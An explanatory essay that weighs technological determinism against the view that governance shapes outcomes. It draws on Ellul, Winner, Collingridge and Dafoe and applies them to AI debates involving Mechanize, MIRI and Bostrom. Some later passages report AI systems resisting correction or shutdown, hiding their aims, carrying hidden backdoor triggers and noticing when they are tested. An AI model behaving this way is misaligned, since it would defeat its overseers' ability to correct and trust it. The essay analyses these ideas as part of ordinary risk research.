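# Who shapes the course of transformative technologies, and does governance matter more than arrival?

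## What it means to ask whether governance matters more than arrival

A transformative technology changes the economy, society or security as much as industrialisation or nuclear weapons did. Historians, philosophers and economists have argued for about a century over what determines those changes. Technological determinism is the family of views that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its main rival, the social construction of technology, is the view that social groups and their choices determine what form a technology takes. The argument was first about factories and railways, and later about nuclear power and artificial intelligence (AI). It matters in practice because people who think a technology's effects follow from its mere existence will try to hasten or stop it, while those who think the effects follow from the rules around it will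 work on the rules.

At least four things about a technology can be open or fixed: whether it comes, when, in what form, and with what effects. People who call a technology inevitable usually mean that it will come, and then talk as though its date, form and effects were settled too. The mechanical tomato harvester, an example from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), shows how one of these can be fixed while others are open. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s. Each one cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s, about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Even if some machine was bound to replace hand-picking, a smaller, cheaper one might have left more growers in business, or a public scheme for displaced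 workers might have changed who bore the losses.

Arrival is the point at which a technology exists and someone can use it, whatever its form or the rules around it. Direction is which of several possible technologies, or versions of one technology, people develop. Governance covers the laws, institutions, norms, contracts and company rules that determine how people build and use a technology. A ban is a form of governance that acts on arrival, so the comparison is between rules that take arrival as given and anything that changes whether or when the technology arrives.

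An actor's influence is the difference between what happens and what would have happened had it chosen otherwise. A company that abandons a product while a rival ships the same thing a month later has only delayed the product by a month. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that pushing a technology down one path counts as an intervention only if others are not already pursuing that path. He added that history is not the sum of everyone's efforts, because a push in one direction can provoke an equal push back. An actor's replaceability is the degree to which others would do the same thing if it did not, and high replaceability can reduce the influence of even a very large company to almost nothing.

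### A worked example

Suppose that no arrival is worth 0, arrival under good rules is worth +10, and arrival under bad rules is worth −10, in whatever unit one likes for human welfare. Let *p* be the probability that the rules turn out good. The expected value of arrival is then

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

Arrival is good on balance only if *p* exceeds 0.5. At *p* = 0.6 its expected value is 2, and raising *p* to 0.7 adds another 2, so a modest improvement in the rules is worth as much as the technology itself. At *p* = 0.5, someone who cared only about expected value would be indifferent to whether the technology arrived, but would still have reason to care about the rules.

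The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If bad rules lead to −1 instead of −10, the expected value becomes 11*p* − 1, which is positive for any *p* above about 0.09. If both outcomes are −10, the expected value is −10 for every *p*.

| Good rules / bad rules | Expected value of arrival | Value at *p* = 0.6 | Gain from raising *p* to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 / −10 | 20*p* − 10 | 2 | 2 |
| +10 / −1 | 11*p* − 1 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
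| −10 / −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

When the bad outcome is mild, arrival is worth about five times as much as improving the rules. When both outcomes are terrible, rules made after arrival are worth nothing, and only preventing or postponing the technology helps. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which row of this table describes it.

The answer depends on how far an actor can move each factor, as well as on the payoffs. In the case with the mild bad outcome, suppose a government could shift the chance of arrival by only one percentage point, because other countries would carry on regardless, but could raise *p* by two points. Its effect on arrival is worth 0.01 × 5.6, or 0.056, and its effect on the rules is worth 0.02 × 11, or 0.22. Arrival matters more to the world, but this government would do about four times as much good by working on the rules. "Governance matters more than arrival"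 can therefore be sound advice for a particular actor even when it is false as a claim about what the outcome depends on.

The same arithmetic shows how a company's influence depends on who would otherwise have built the technology. With the original payoffs, if *p* is 0.6 when a careful company builds it first and 0.5 when its rival does, the careful company's influence is 2. If the rival would have been just as careful, the first company's influence is 0, however much the technology changes the world.

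The example can also include timing and direction. If *p* is 0.4 today and would be 0.6 after five years of preparation, arrival now is worth −2 and arrival later is worth +2, before subtracting whatever people lose by waiting. Direction changes the payoffs themselves. At *p* = 0.6, developing a version whose bad outcome is −1 instead of −10 is worth an extra 3.6, with no change in the rules. Real rules are not simply good or bad, and there are no agreed numbers for any of this. The example is useful mainly for getting people to say which quantity they think is large and which they think they can change.

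### Technology as a force of its own

The best-known case that nobody can do much to change the course of technology comes from *La Technique* (1954), by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. It appeared in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964. Elwell (2026) explains in *Technique and Control* that Ellul's "technique" covers any rational method for reaching a goal as efficiently as possible, so it includes bureaucracy, advertising and teaching methods as well as machines.

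Ellul's argument rests on a process he called automatism. People measure and compare the available methods, and once one proves the most efficient, there is no real decision left to make. The person who seems to choose is only recording the result. In a passage reprinted in No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010), he gives the example of a newly feasible surgical operation, which he says "is not an object of choice". He goes further in his later book *The Technological System*, writing that technology "maps its own route", a line quoted in *Technique and Control*.

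Ellul accepted that older societies could and did turn techniques down. He also thought that capitalism often holds technique back, because firms want to pay off their old machines before buying new ones and use patents to protect inferior products. He still expected automatism to prevail. As Elwell notes, Ellul's account is weak in that it plays down the role of governments and firms in driving innovation. An early electronic computer was developed because Allied armies needed artillery tables, and the US Department of Defense paid for the network that became the internet. These look like organisations with purposes and budgets, and one can ask what would have happened had they spent the money on something else.

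Lewis Mumford, the American critic and historian, divided technology into two traditions that he traced back to the late Neolithic: an authoritarian one that was powerful but unstable, and a democratic one that was weaker but more durable. In his later writing, he treated "the Machine" as a force in its own right, with people as its cogs.

Winner is harder to classify. Dafoe groups him with Ellul and Mumford, but Van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, interprets him as thinking that technology only looks autonomous because we misconceive it. Winner's 1980 essay partly supports both readings. He rejects what he calls naive technological determinism, the idea that technology develops purely from an internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. He equally rejects the reply that only the surrounding social system matters, because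 it implies that technical things do not matter at all.

Winner's own position divides technologies by how much choice they leave people. Many are flexible, and people can settle political questions through their design. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper works. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, but he used them to break the moulders' union and dropped them after three years. The case is awkward for Ellul because McCormick knowingly adopted a method that was not the most efficient. Winner argues that people have the most freedom to choose when a flexible technology is first introduced, and that this freedom almost vanishes once money, equipment and habit have built up around the initial design.

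Winner considers other technologies inherently political. His clearest example is the atomic bomb, which any state that has one, democratic or not, must keep under a rigid, centralised chain of command. For these technologies, the decisive choice is whether to adopt them at all, because no redesign makes a significant difference. In the worked example, this means the good and bad payoffs are close together, so *p* has little effect. Winner also distinguishes technologies that *require* a certain political arrangement from those that are only *compatible* with it, as advocates of solar power said it was with local democracy. He doubts the solar advocates' claim, and he thinks defenders of nuclear power are "dead wrong" to believe that better reactor design could fix its social effects. People often disagree about which class a technology belongs to, and Winner offers no general test for deciding.

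### The constructivists' reply

From the 1980s, a younger group of sociologists studied how particular inventions had developed. They found people with competing ideas of what each invention was for, and no autonomous force at work. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the approach in 1984, and the bicycle became its standard example.

Pinch and Bijker argued that the high-wheeled penny-farthing looks like a primitive step towards the low, chain-driven "safety" bicycle only in hindsight. The well-off young men who rode penny-farthings wanted speed, spectacle and some danger, and by those standards it was a good machine. Other people wanted to arrive unhurt, and women had to consider how to ride in a skirt. Some riders saw the air-filled tyre as a source of comfort, and others saw it as an ugly nuisance. It won general acceptance once bicycles fitted with it began to win races, which made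 it a solution to a different problem, speed. Pinch and Bijker called this settling of the argument "closure". Their wider rule was that historians should explain successes and failures by the same kinds of cause, without assuming that the winner won because it was "better", a word that has no meaning until some group has decided what the technology is for.

This became the ordinary view among specialists. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* reports that historians and sociologists of technology now find talk of inevitability "laughable". The view has had much less effect on everyone else. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* observes that public figures, with Bernie Sanders as its main example, still describe AI as an independent force that people must adapt to.

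The specialists seem somewhat overconfident. Van de Poel points out that Bijker's model does not include what is technically feasible at a given time as an independent factor. In 1993 Winner complained that the constructivists explain where technologies come from but ignore their effects, including those on people who had no say in the design. The bicycle example is also about the form a technology takes. It shows that the front wheel could have stayed large for longer, but not that Europe could have gone without bicycles, and still less that anyone could have chosen their effects on city life.

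Dafoe traces the disagreement to differences in method. Scholars who study single decisions up close tend to find choice, while those who study long trends tend to find determinism. Dafoe himself attributes that determinism to military and economic competition.

The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a different reconciliation, based on age. While a technology is young, society can shape it deliberately. As it grows into a large system, with trained staff, invested capital and other systems that depend on it, it acquires what he called technological momentum and begins to behave much as the determinists say. Once builders had spread American cities out to suit the car, for example, it became very hard to create dense, walkable centres. Momentum is a matter of degree, and Hughes thought that even mature systems could be influenced. Economists and historians disagree about path dependence, the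 empirical question of how often early choices shut out good alternatives.

### The dilemma of control

If Hughes is right, it makes sense to act early, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is difficult. His summary, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

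*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the harm exists or is coming, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid it. Collingridge claims that the two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In 1908 the design and use of the car were easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone knows about the harms, but fuel supply, roads and housing have grown up around the car, so changing it means changing many other things as well.

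The payoff example shows how a sensible regulator can learn too late that a rule was worth imposing. Suppose that imposing a rule lowers the payoff by 1.5 but, while the technology is young, would also raise *p* by 0.1. That increase in *p* is worth 2 if the bad outcome is −10, which justifies the rule, but only 1.1 if the bad outcome is −1, which does not. Early on, the regulator cannot tell which value is right. Twenty years later the regulator knows that the bad outcome is −10, but the same rule would now raise *p* by only 0.02. That is worth 0.4, so the rule is no longer justified.

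Collingridge thought early prediction was impossible but still saw hope for control. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he took as warnings: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power stations and the space shuttle.

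Croy objects to this advice because corrigibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge said nobody has that kind of foresight. Croy replies that foresight comes in degrees. People could predict far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908, and for many technologies, what people know falls somewhere between ignorance and hindsight. While knowledge is scarce, he would pursue several versions of a technology at once and make sure that some of them are easy to reverse. Van de Poel prefers to delay entrenchment and learn from small, supervised trials, as medicine does with new drugs.

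Both proposals need time and a willingness to keep more than one option open. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge saw that competition threatens this, because competing firms or states can become so fixed on perfecting a single line of development that nobody explores the alternatives.

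## The view that competition fixes the path of technology

Competition between firms and states could produce the effects that Ellul attributed to technique itself. If the users of a more effective method take customers or territory from everyone else, the method will spread even among people who dislike it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil make the boldest recent version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They think people's decisions now will make little difference to which technologies arrive, in what order and in what form. They expect those technologies to include AI that replaces human labour altogether.

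The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work tasks, such as debugging an application, and sells them to leading AI companies for training their models. Its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice. The essay's conclusion is good for the company's business, which is a reason to check the steps of the argument carefully but doesn't make any of them wrong.

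### From the technology tree to full automation

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before learning to generate it. Barnett and colleagues call this structure the "tech tree" and say that people discover it rather than design it. Few people would dispute the dependence, but it only determines which inventions must come before others. Many inventions are within reach at any moment, and the tree does not determine which of them people will pursue first.

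They therefore argue that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. As part of the evidence, they note that inventors working independently have often reached the same result at almost the same time. For AI, they use the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe similarly told 80,000 Hours that some of the central ideas behind neural networks came long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. If they had come late, he thinks, cheap computing would soon have let any doctoral student find them by experiment. On this account, a breakthrough is likely within a certain window, and individual researchers mostly affect when in that window it happens.

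The other evidence is that isolated societies converge on similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, which develops AI models aligned to individual users, wrote the most detailed reply, *Technocalvinism* (2025). He points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but he notes that people could have pushed barrows. He also mentions a geared astronomical calculator that the ancient Greeks built in the second century BC. Nobody made anything as complex again until at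 least the fourteenth century. These examples seriously weaken the claim that technologies appear soon after they become possible. They are weaker evidence against the claim that societies in contact with each other end up with the same equipment, since the Spanish did bring wheeled transport to Mexico.

Barnett and colleagues also have to explain why societies have been able to restrict some technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning. They say nuclear power has substitutes that work about as well, and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. In their view, efforts to forgo a technology fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can match, and their main example is nuclear weapons.

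Drago rightly objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim halfway through. They begin by saying that all technologies come in roughly a set order, and end up defending the inevitability of a few decisive ones. The second claim is much more plausible, but it leaves a lot of technology open to choice. Drago also calls their position unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology people did without was never decisive. That seems too strong, since one could estimate a technology's advantage and look for substitutes before knowing whether societies adopted it. However, Barnett and colleagues do not propose a way to measure either. Whether a substitute exists also depends partly on what people have chosen to fund, so a technology that is irreplaceable today may not be in thirty years. Renewable energy, for example, was too expensive to replace fossil fuels until governments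 and investors spent heavily on making it cheaper.

The last step of the argument applies this to AI. A machine could in principle perform any task, so a country that refuses AI would fall far behind the others. Barnett and colleagues think that tools that assist workers will lose out to full automation. In their example, someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. As long as the technology needs a person, the number of people limits the output, and full automation removes that limit.

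I find no obvious flaw in this where buyers care only about the result and the law allows either method.

The argument is weaker on what happens afterwards. In an earlier article quoted by Drago, Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. In another post Drago quotes, Mechanize expects most people to live well anyway, because governments already redistribute income on a large scale. A good outcome would then depend on tax and property law surviving in a world where most people no longer have labour to withdraw. Mechanize believes that *p*, in the worked example, is high, but that does not show that nobody can change it. A self-described technodeterminist complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that the essay argues for inevitability at length but supports its optimism with only a paragraph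 and a half of possibilities.

### The door and the push

Dafoe gives a fuller account of how competition drives the adoption of technology, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. In his theory, once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. An old argument against determinism is that technology merely opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

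The theory can explain changes that few people would have chosen. Dafoe cites evidence that the typical person's health and welfare fell between the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Farming spread anyway, plausibly because farming societies could feed more people on the same land and so raise more fighters than their competitors.

Dafoe describes several levels of selection, each of which limits the ones below it. At the bottom are individual psychology and local circumstances, where a few people can build largely what they like. Culture comes next. Anyone who wants a new practice to spread widely, even a new kind of art, eventually needs money for it and must avoid too much opposition, so economic competition starts to matter. Over longer periods, a way of life also has to survive military competition with its neighbours. In his thesis, Dafoe put the environment at the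 top, because a society can defeat all its rivals and still fail to sustain itself on its land.

The levels help explain why close-up studies tend to find choice and long-run studies tend to find necessity. Wars are rare from day to day, so a sociologist watching engineers at work sees people with ideas and interests. But over several centuries, military competition is nearly always present. Dafoe compares the long-run historian to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon before anybody knows why they do. Scientists who study ripples from wind and stones would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because nobody could explain it.

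Competition can also shape behaviour without anyone losing a war or going bankrupt. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes, and governments reform because they can imagine defeat. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection". Including it makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. He acknowledges that another scholar could attribute the same reforms to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. When a minister cites a foreign threat to win a budget dispute, it is hard to tell whether the threat caused the spending or only helped to justify it.

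### Japan and the steamships

Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had openly gone against competitive pressure, and found one in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years from the early seventeenth century. Japan had firearms at the start of the period. By Dafoe's account, the shogunate brought the gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. In fact, feudal domains kept stocks of matchlocks and farmers used them against wild animals, but Japan did largely stop improving guns and using them in war, and it fell far behind Europe.

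In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannons, gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to come back with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government took power in the emperor's name and set out to learn everything it could from the West. By 1941 Japan was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

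Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice could last only as long as Western powers refrained from forcing a different one on it. That seems right, but the choice still lasted two centuries. Japan could sustain it because the shogunate had ended the wars between Japanese lords, which left domestic rivals little reason to rearm, and because the sea made invasion difficult. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that a state on the steppes of Asia would have had far less freedom. After 1853, foreign pressure made modern ships and weapons nearly compulsory, but Japanese factions still fought over who would govern the country.

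This is a single case, and Dafoe chose it partly because it is unusually clear. His milder example, taken from Hughes, is British electricity. Britain long kept small, local power systems that suited its ideas about local democracy, but replaced them with a national grid when they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had created the body that built the grid by 1926, so cost was evidently pushing Britain towards a grid well before the war.

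Dafoe argues that societies have the most choice over technology where rivals cannot easily reach them, where the alternatives work about equally well, or where a practice does not need to spread. He thinks military competition has weakened considerably in the modern era, which loosens one of the highest constraints on that choice, although governments still respond to warnings about falling behind an adversary. People also have more freedom before they invest heavily in a new system.

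Agreement between the competitors could remove much of the pressure. In the same interview, Dafoe describes global coordination as almost necessary and sufficient for AI to go well, because coordinated states could deploy AI only as far as they judged it safe. His determinism is therefore conditional, unlike the Mechanize essay's. Competition depends on how states and firms treat each other, and they can change that, though they rarely do.

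### If every capability eventually comes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a form of inevitability that does not depend on competition. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This "technological completion conjecture" concerns capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular machines. He reasons that even if nobody funds the direct route to a capability, better instruments and wider knowledge will eventually make that route so easy that a tiny effort is enough, unless people reach the capability indirectly first.

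Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even after an indefinitely long effort. Or some important capability might require a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues.

The conjecture sets no date. A capability would satisfy it whether it arrived in 2030 or 2530, so it gives little support to the claim that full automation must come this century. Bostrom says explicitly that the order of inventions, the social and legal frameworks around them, individual choices and chance may all affect the results, and that people may obtain a capability and never use it. He also allows that if history were rerun, there might be no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of invention.

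Nuclear weapons show how much can remain undecided after a technology arrives. In 1983, when they had existed for 38 years, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Drago cites him as an example of human agency. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might have retaliated. Someone could therefore accept all of Bostrom's conjecture and still think that governance decides most of what matters.

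### Opposite advice from similar premises

Barnett and colleagues conclude that people should speed up automation. They expect it to bring medical cures that extend billions of lives, and they think barriers "will only delay the inevitable". But delay can be very valuable if it gives people time to prepare. In the earlier example, five years of preparation turned arrival from a loss into a gain, before subtracting the harm from waiting. If preparation would achieve nothing, delay only means that more people die before the cures arrive. To justify haste, Barnett and colleagues therefore need to argue that preparation is worth less than the cures people would miss in the meantime, and they do not make that argument.

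A further problem is that Mechanize's engineers are not hastening any cures if other companies would automate the economy just as soon without them. If their work does bring automation forward, people can delay automation by declining to do it. Drago compares Mechanize with Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. Someone can be sure that a thing will happen and still want it sooner, so this is not quite a contradiction, but urging people to act assumes that they have some control over the date.

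Dafoe agrees with much of this view and advises people to work on what competition will not undo. Companies already have a strong commercial reason to make AI do what customers ask. Researchers worried about safety helped to develop one method for this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that without investment in safety, the market might have produced something similar about two years later. He would rather these researchers worked on problems that today's products give companies little reason to solve in time, such as a future system that hides its aims. He is more doubtful about attempts to change the order in which technologies arrive.

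His career suggests he does not think structure decides everything. He left the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation he had founded, for DeepMind, partly because he believes the ideas and character of a few decision-makers can matter enormously at pivotal moments. This fits his theory if competition sets the limits over decades and individuals decide what happens within them.

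Drago wants people to compete with full automation by building AI that helps a person complete a task without replacing them. He expects strong demand from people whose jobs are at risk, and hopes that many customers will make such tools better and cheaper, as happened with solar panels. He thinks this has to start before automation takes away those customers' spending power. Like Mechanize, he has a product to sell, and some of his evidence is out of date. In October 2025 he could argue that assistive tools were more useful than the unreliable AI agents then available. By December 2026, agents were often completing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The cleaning example remains a serious long-run objection to his plan, and he does not claim that the plan is sure to work.

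Other critics of the Mechanize essay question its assumption that humanity will remain as bad at acting together as it is now. Societies have sometimes ended competition between smaller groups by forming larger ones. The Tokugawa shogunate did this by force after more than a century of civil war, which is partly why it could restrict guns. States might act together more often by agreement if they had better ways to negotiate and to check that others were keeping their promises.

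AI might help with this. Dafoe describes a Google DeepMind system, the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground for people who disagree about a policy. In DeepMind's study, it did this better than hired human mediators. He also imagines AI delegates that negotiate in private and reveal only the final deal, so that neither side gives away its secrets by bargaining. But he warns that AI systems may have more trouble reading each other than people do, and that someone could plant a hidden trigger that reverses a system's behaviour.

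Time is the harder problem, because political institutions have usually taken generations to develop, while Barnett thought in 2025 that automation might push wages below subsistence within 20 years. If humanity learns to coordinate only after that happens, it will be too late to decide whether to automate, but perhaps not too late to change who benefits.

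## The view that arrival itself decides the outcome

People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone and its most enthusiastic promoters want opposite things, but both think the outcome depends mainly on whether the technology arrives. The pessimists think any agreement made after automation would come too late, while the promoters think hardly any agreement is necessary. In the payoff example, both would assign similar values to the results of good and bad rules. The pessimists would put both at about −10, and an optimist might put them at +10 and +8. With the optimist's values, arrival is worth 9.2 at *p* = 0.6, and raising *p* to 0.7 adds only 0.2.

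### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the pessimists' case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than people at every cognitive task. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a shorter version of the argument, which has five main steps.

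1. Progress will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within about a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because nobody can finish a long task without working around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish needs no feelings to get past whatever its opponent does. A far more capable system could treat people who try to correct it or switch it off as obstacles too.
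3. Developers cannot choose those goals. They write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and they do not know what aims come out of the process. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's comparison with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy.
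4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals. People destroy the forests where orangutans live without bearing them any ill will, and a superintelligence could do the same to people.
5. Engineers get only one try. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares the problem to repairing a space probe. In 1982 NASA sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to help its ageing battery. The update overwrote the data that pointed the antenna at Earth, and NASA never regained contact.

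If the third step is right, the builder's identity and intentions do not matter, because a careful company has no better way of putting its intentions into the machine than a reckless one. MIRI therefore considers a superintelligence equally deadly whether a company or an army builds it, in a democracy or a dictatorship. The competitive pressure that Dafoe describes would also disappear, because the winner of the race would die with everyone else.

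In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky also argues that stopping one person or company would not stop AI development, because others would take their place. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the company, he thinks Hassabis would lose his job to someone who would carry on. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its chips. Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the lives at stake, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. A national ban would also fail, because a data centre abroad would be just as dangerous.

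On this view, the only governance that counts is prevention everywhere. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything less than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*. He wants the specialised chips that train and run large AI models gathered in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, he would have other states destroy it with conventional weapons. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement proposes monitoring any training run above 10²² operations and banning any above 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twenty times that upper limit.

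The book's title is more absolute than its argument, which is about superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think superintelligence is inherently deadly, and MIRI wants a halt until scientists agree that it can be built safely. If researchers learned how to give an AI system a chosen goal and confirm that it had that goal, who built it and under what rules would matter a great deal.

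Their history is also hard to reconcile with the argument about replaceability. In a passage reproduced in *Book Review*, they admit with some regret that MIRI introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major funder. They also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start it. If other people would soon have founded similar companies, MIRI changed little. Their regret makes more sense if a few years' delay, or different founders, could have mattered.

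A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to make AI pursue the intended goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third question leaves the most room for governance. Several years of increasingly capable but beatable systems would give developers failures to learn from, and might frighten governments into acting.

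In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), object that the pessimists' case cannot be tested. MIRI argues that a system's good behaviour while it has no chance of seizing power is very little evidence of what it would do if it had one. Yudkowsky adds that the latest models usually notice when someone is testing them. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that no amount of good behaviour could count against the theory.

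That goes too far, because evidence other than behaviour could count. One group of researchers could train models to have hidden aims, and a second group, not told what the aims were, could try to identify them from the models' internal workings. If the second group kept succeeding as the models became more capable, and could also remove the aims, the third step of the argument would be in serious doubt. Since the book's claim is about *anyone* who builds superintelligence, one developer with a reliable method would refute it. The world would still have to deal with developers who did not use the method, but that is a problem of governance after arrival, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will survive to face it.

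### The urn of inventions

Bostrom has proposed a more general theory of dangerous arrivals, in which AI is one of many technologies that could be dangerous. *How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they have no way of putting a ball back.

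In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom proposes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even at their own expense. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

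He describes four types of vulnerability, which FBK Magazine also sets out. In one, a weapon is so simple that one person could destroy a city with it, as might have happened if physics had allowed people to make nuclear bombs at home. In another, a technology gives a powerful state a strong reason to do enormous damage, perhaps because whoever strikes first would win. In a third, a technology tempts millions of people to do a little harm each, as in a much more severe version of climate change. In the last, a technology carries a danger that nobody recognises before using it. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect is closest to this last type, because its builders would not intend the destruction.

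The protection needed depends on the type of black ball. If one person in a million would use a home-made weapon of mass destruction, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 attackers, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore thinks that some black balls would require the authorities to watch nearly everyone nearly all the time. He imagines a compulsory "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software that alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. Surveillance of citizens would do little against a state that wants to strike first, so preventing such an attack would require an authority able to restrain states.

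Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a particular kind of black ball, such as a biological weapon that could kill billions of people in a single use. Critics often say that he recommends it outright, but a comment under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay criticising his hypothesis, rightly corrects this. He says the reason for creating such powers is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he also discusses their dangers. But a surveillance system takes years to build, so people would have to build it before knowing whether they needed it, and in the meantime it could help a tyrant stay in power.

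Another objection, in the discussion under *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, is that the urn makes technological development look more deterministic than it is. If people keep drawing at random, they will eventually draw any black ball the urn contains, but real researchers have some idea of what they are reaching for. A ball's colour can also depend on earlier draws, because an engineered virus is much less dangerous to a society that already has fast vaccines and clean indoor air. Bostrom's definition allows for this, since a black ball destroys civilisation only by default. His hypothesis therefore leaves much more room for governance than the urn suggests, because it implies that civilisation can survive some technologies only with institutions that do not yet exist.

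### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. In his view, free markets and invention reinforce each other and make everyone richer. He thinks medicine is still primitive compared with what people and AI could achieve together, and he concludes that slowing AI down kills people. Fortune (2023) quotes him as calling it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that would have saved them was blocked.

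404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* objects that Andreessen is attacking a straw man, because most people who want rules for technology also like technology. His moral argument is also incomplete. If the deaths from delaying a cure count against the people who caused the delay, then the deaths from releasing an unsafe system count against the people who hurried. The manifesto is persuasive only to someone who already thinks hurrying would cause few deaths.

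Barnett (2026) gives a more careful version in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He expects much greater prosperity and a wider choice of products, as well as the medical cures that he and his Mechanize co-founders predicted. He thinks these benefits to people now alive are most of the justification for speeding AI up.

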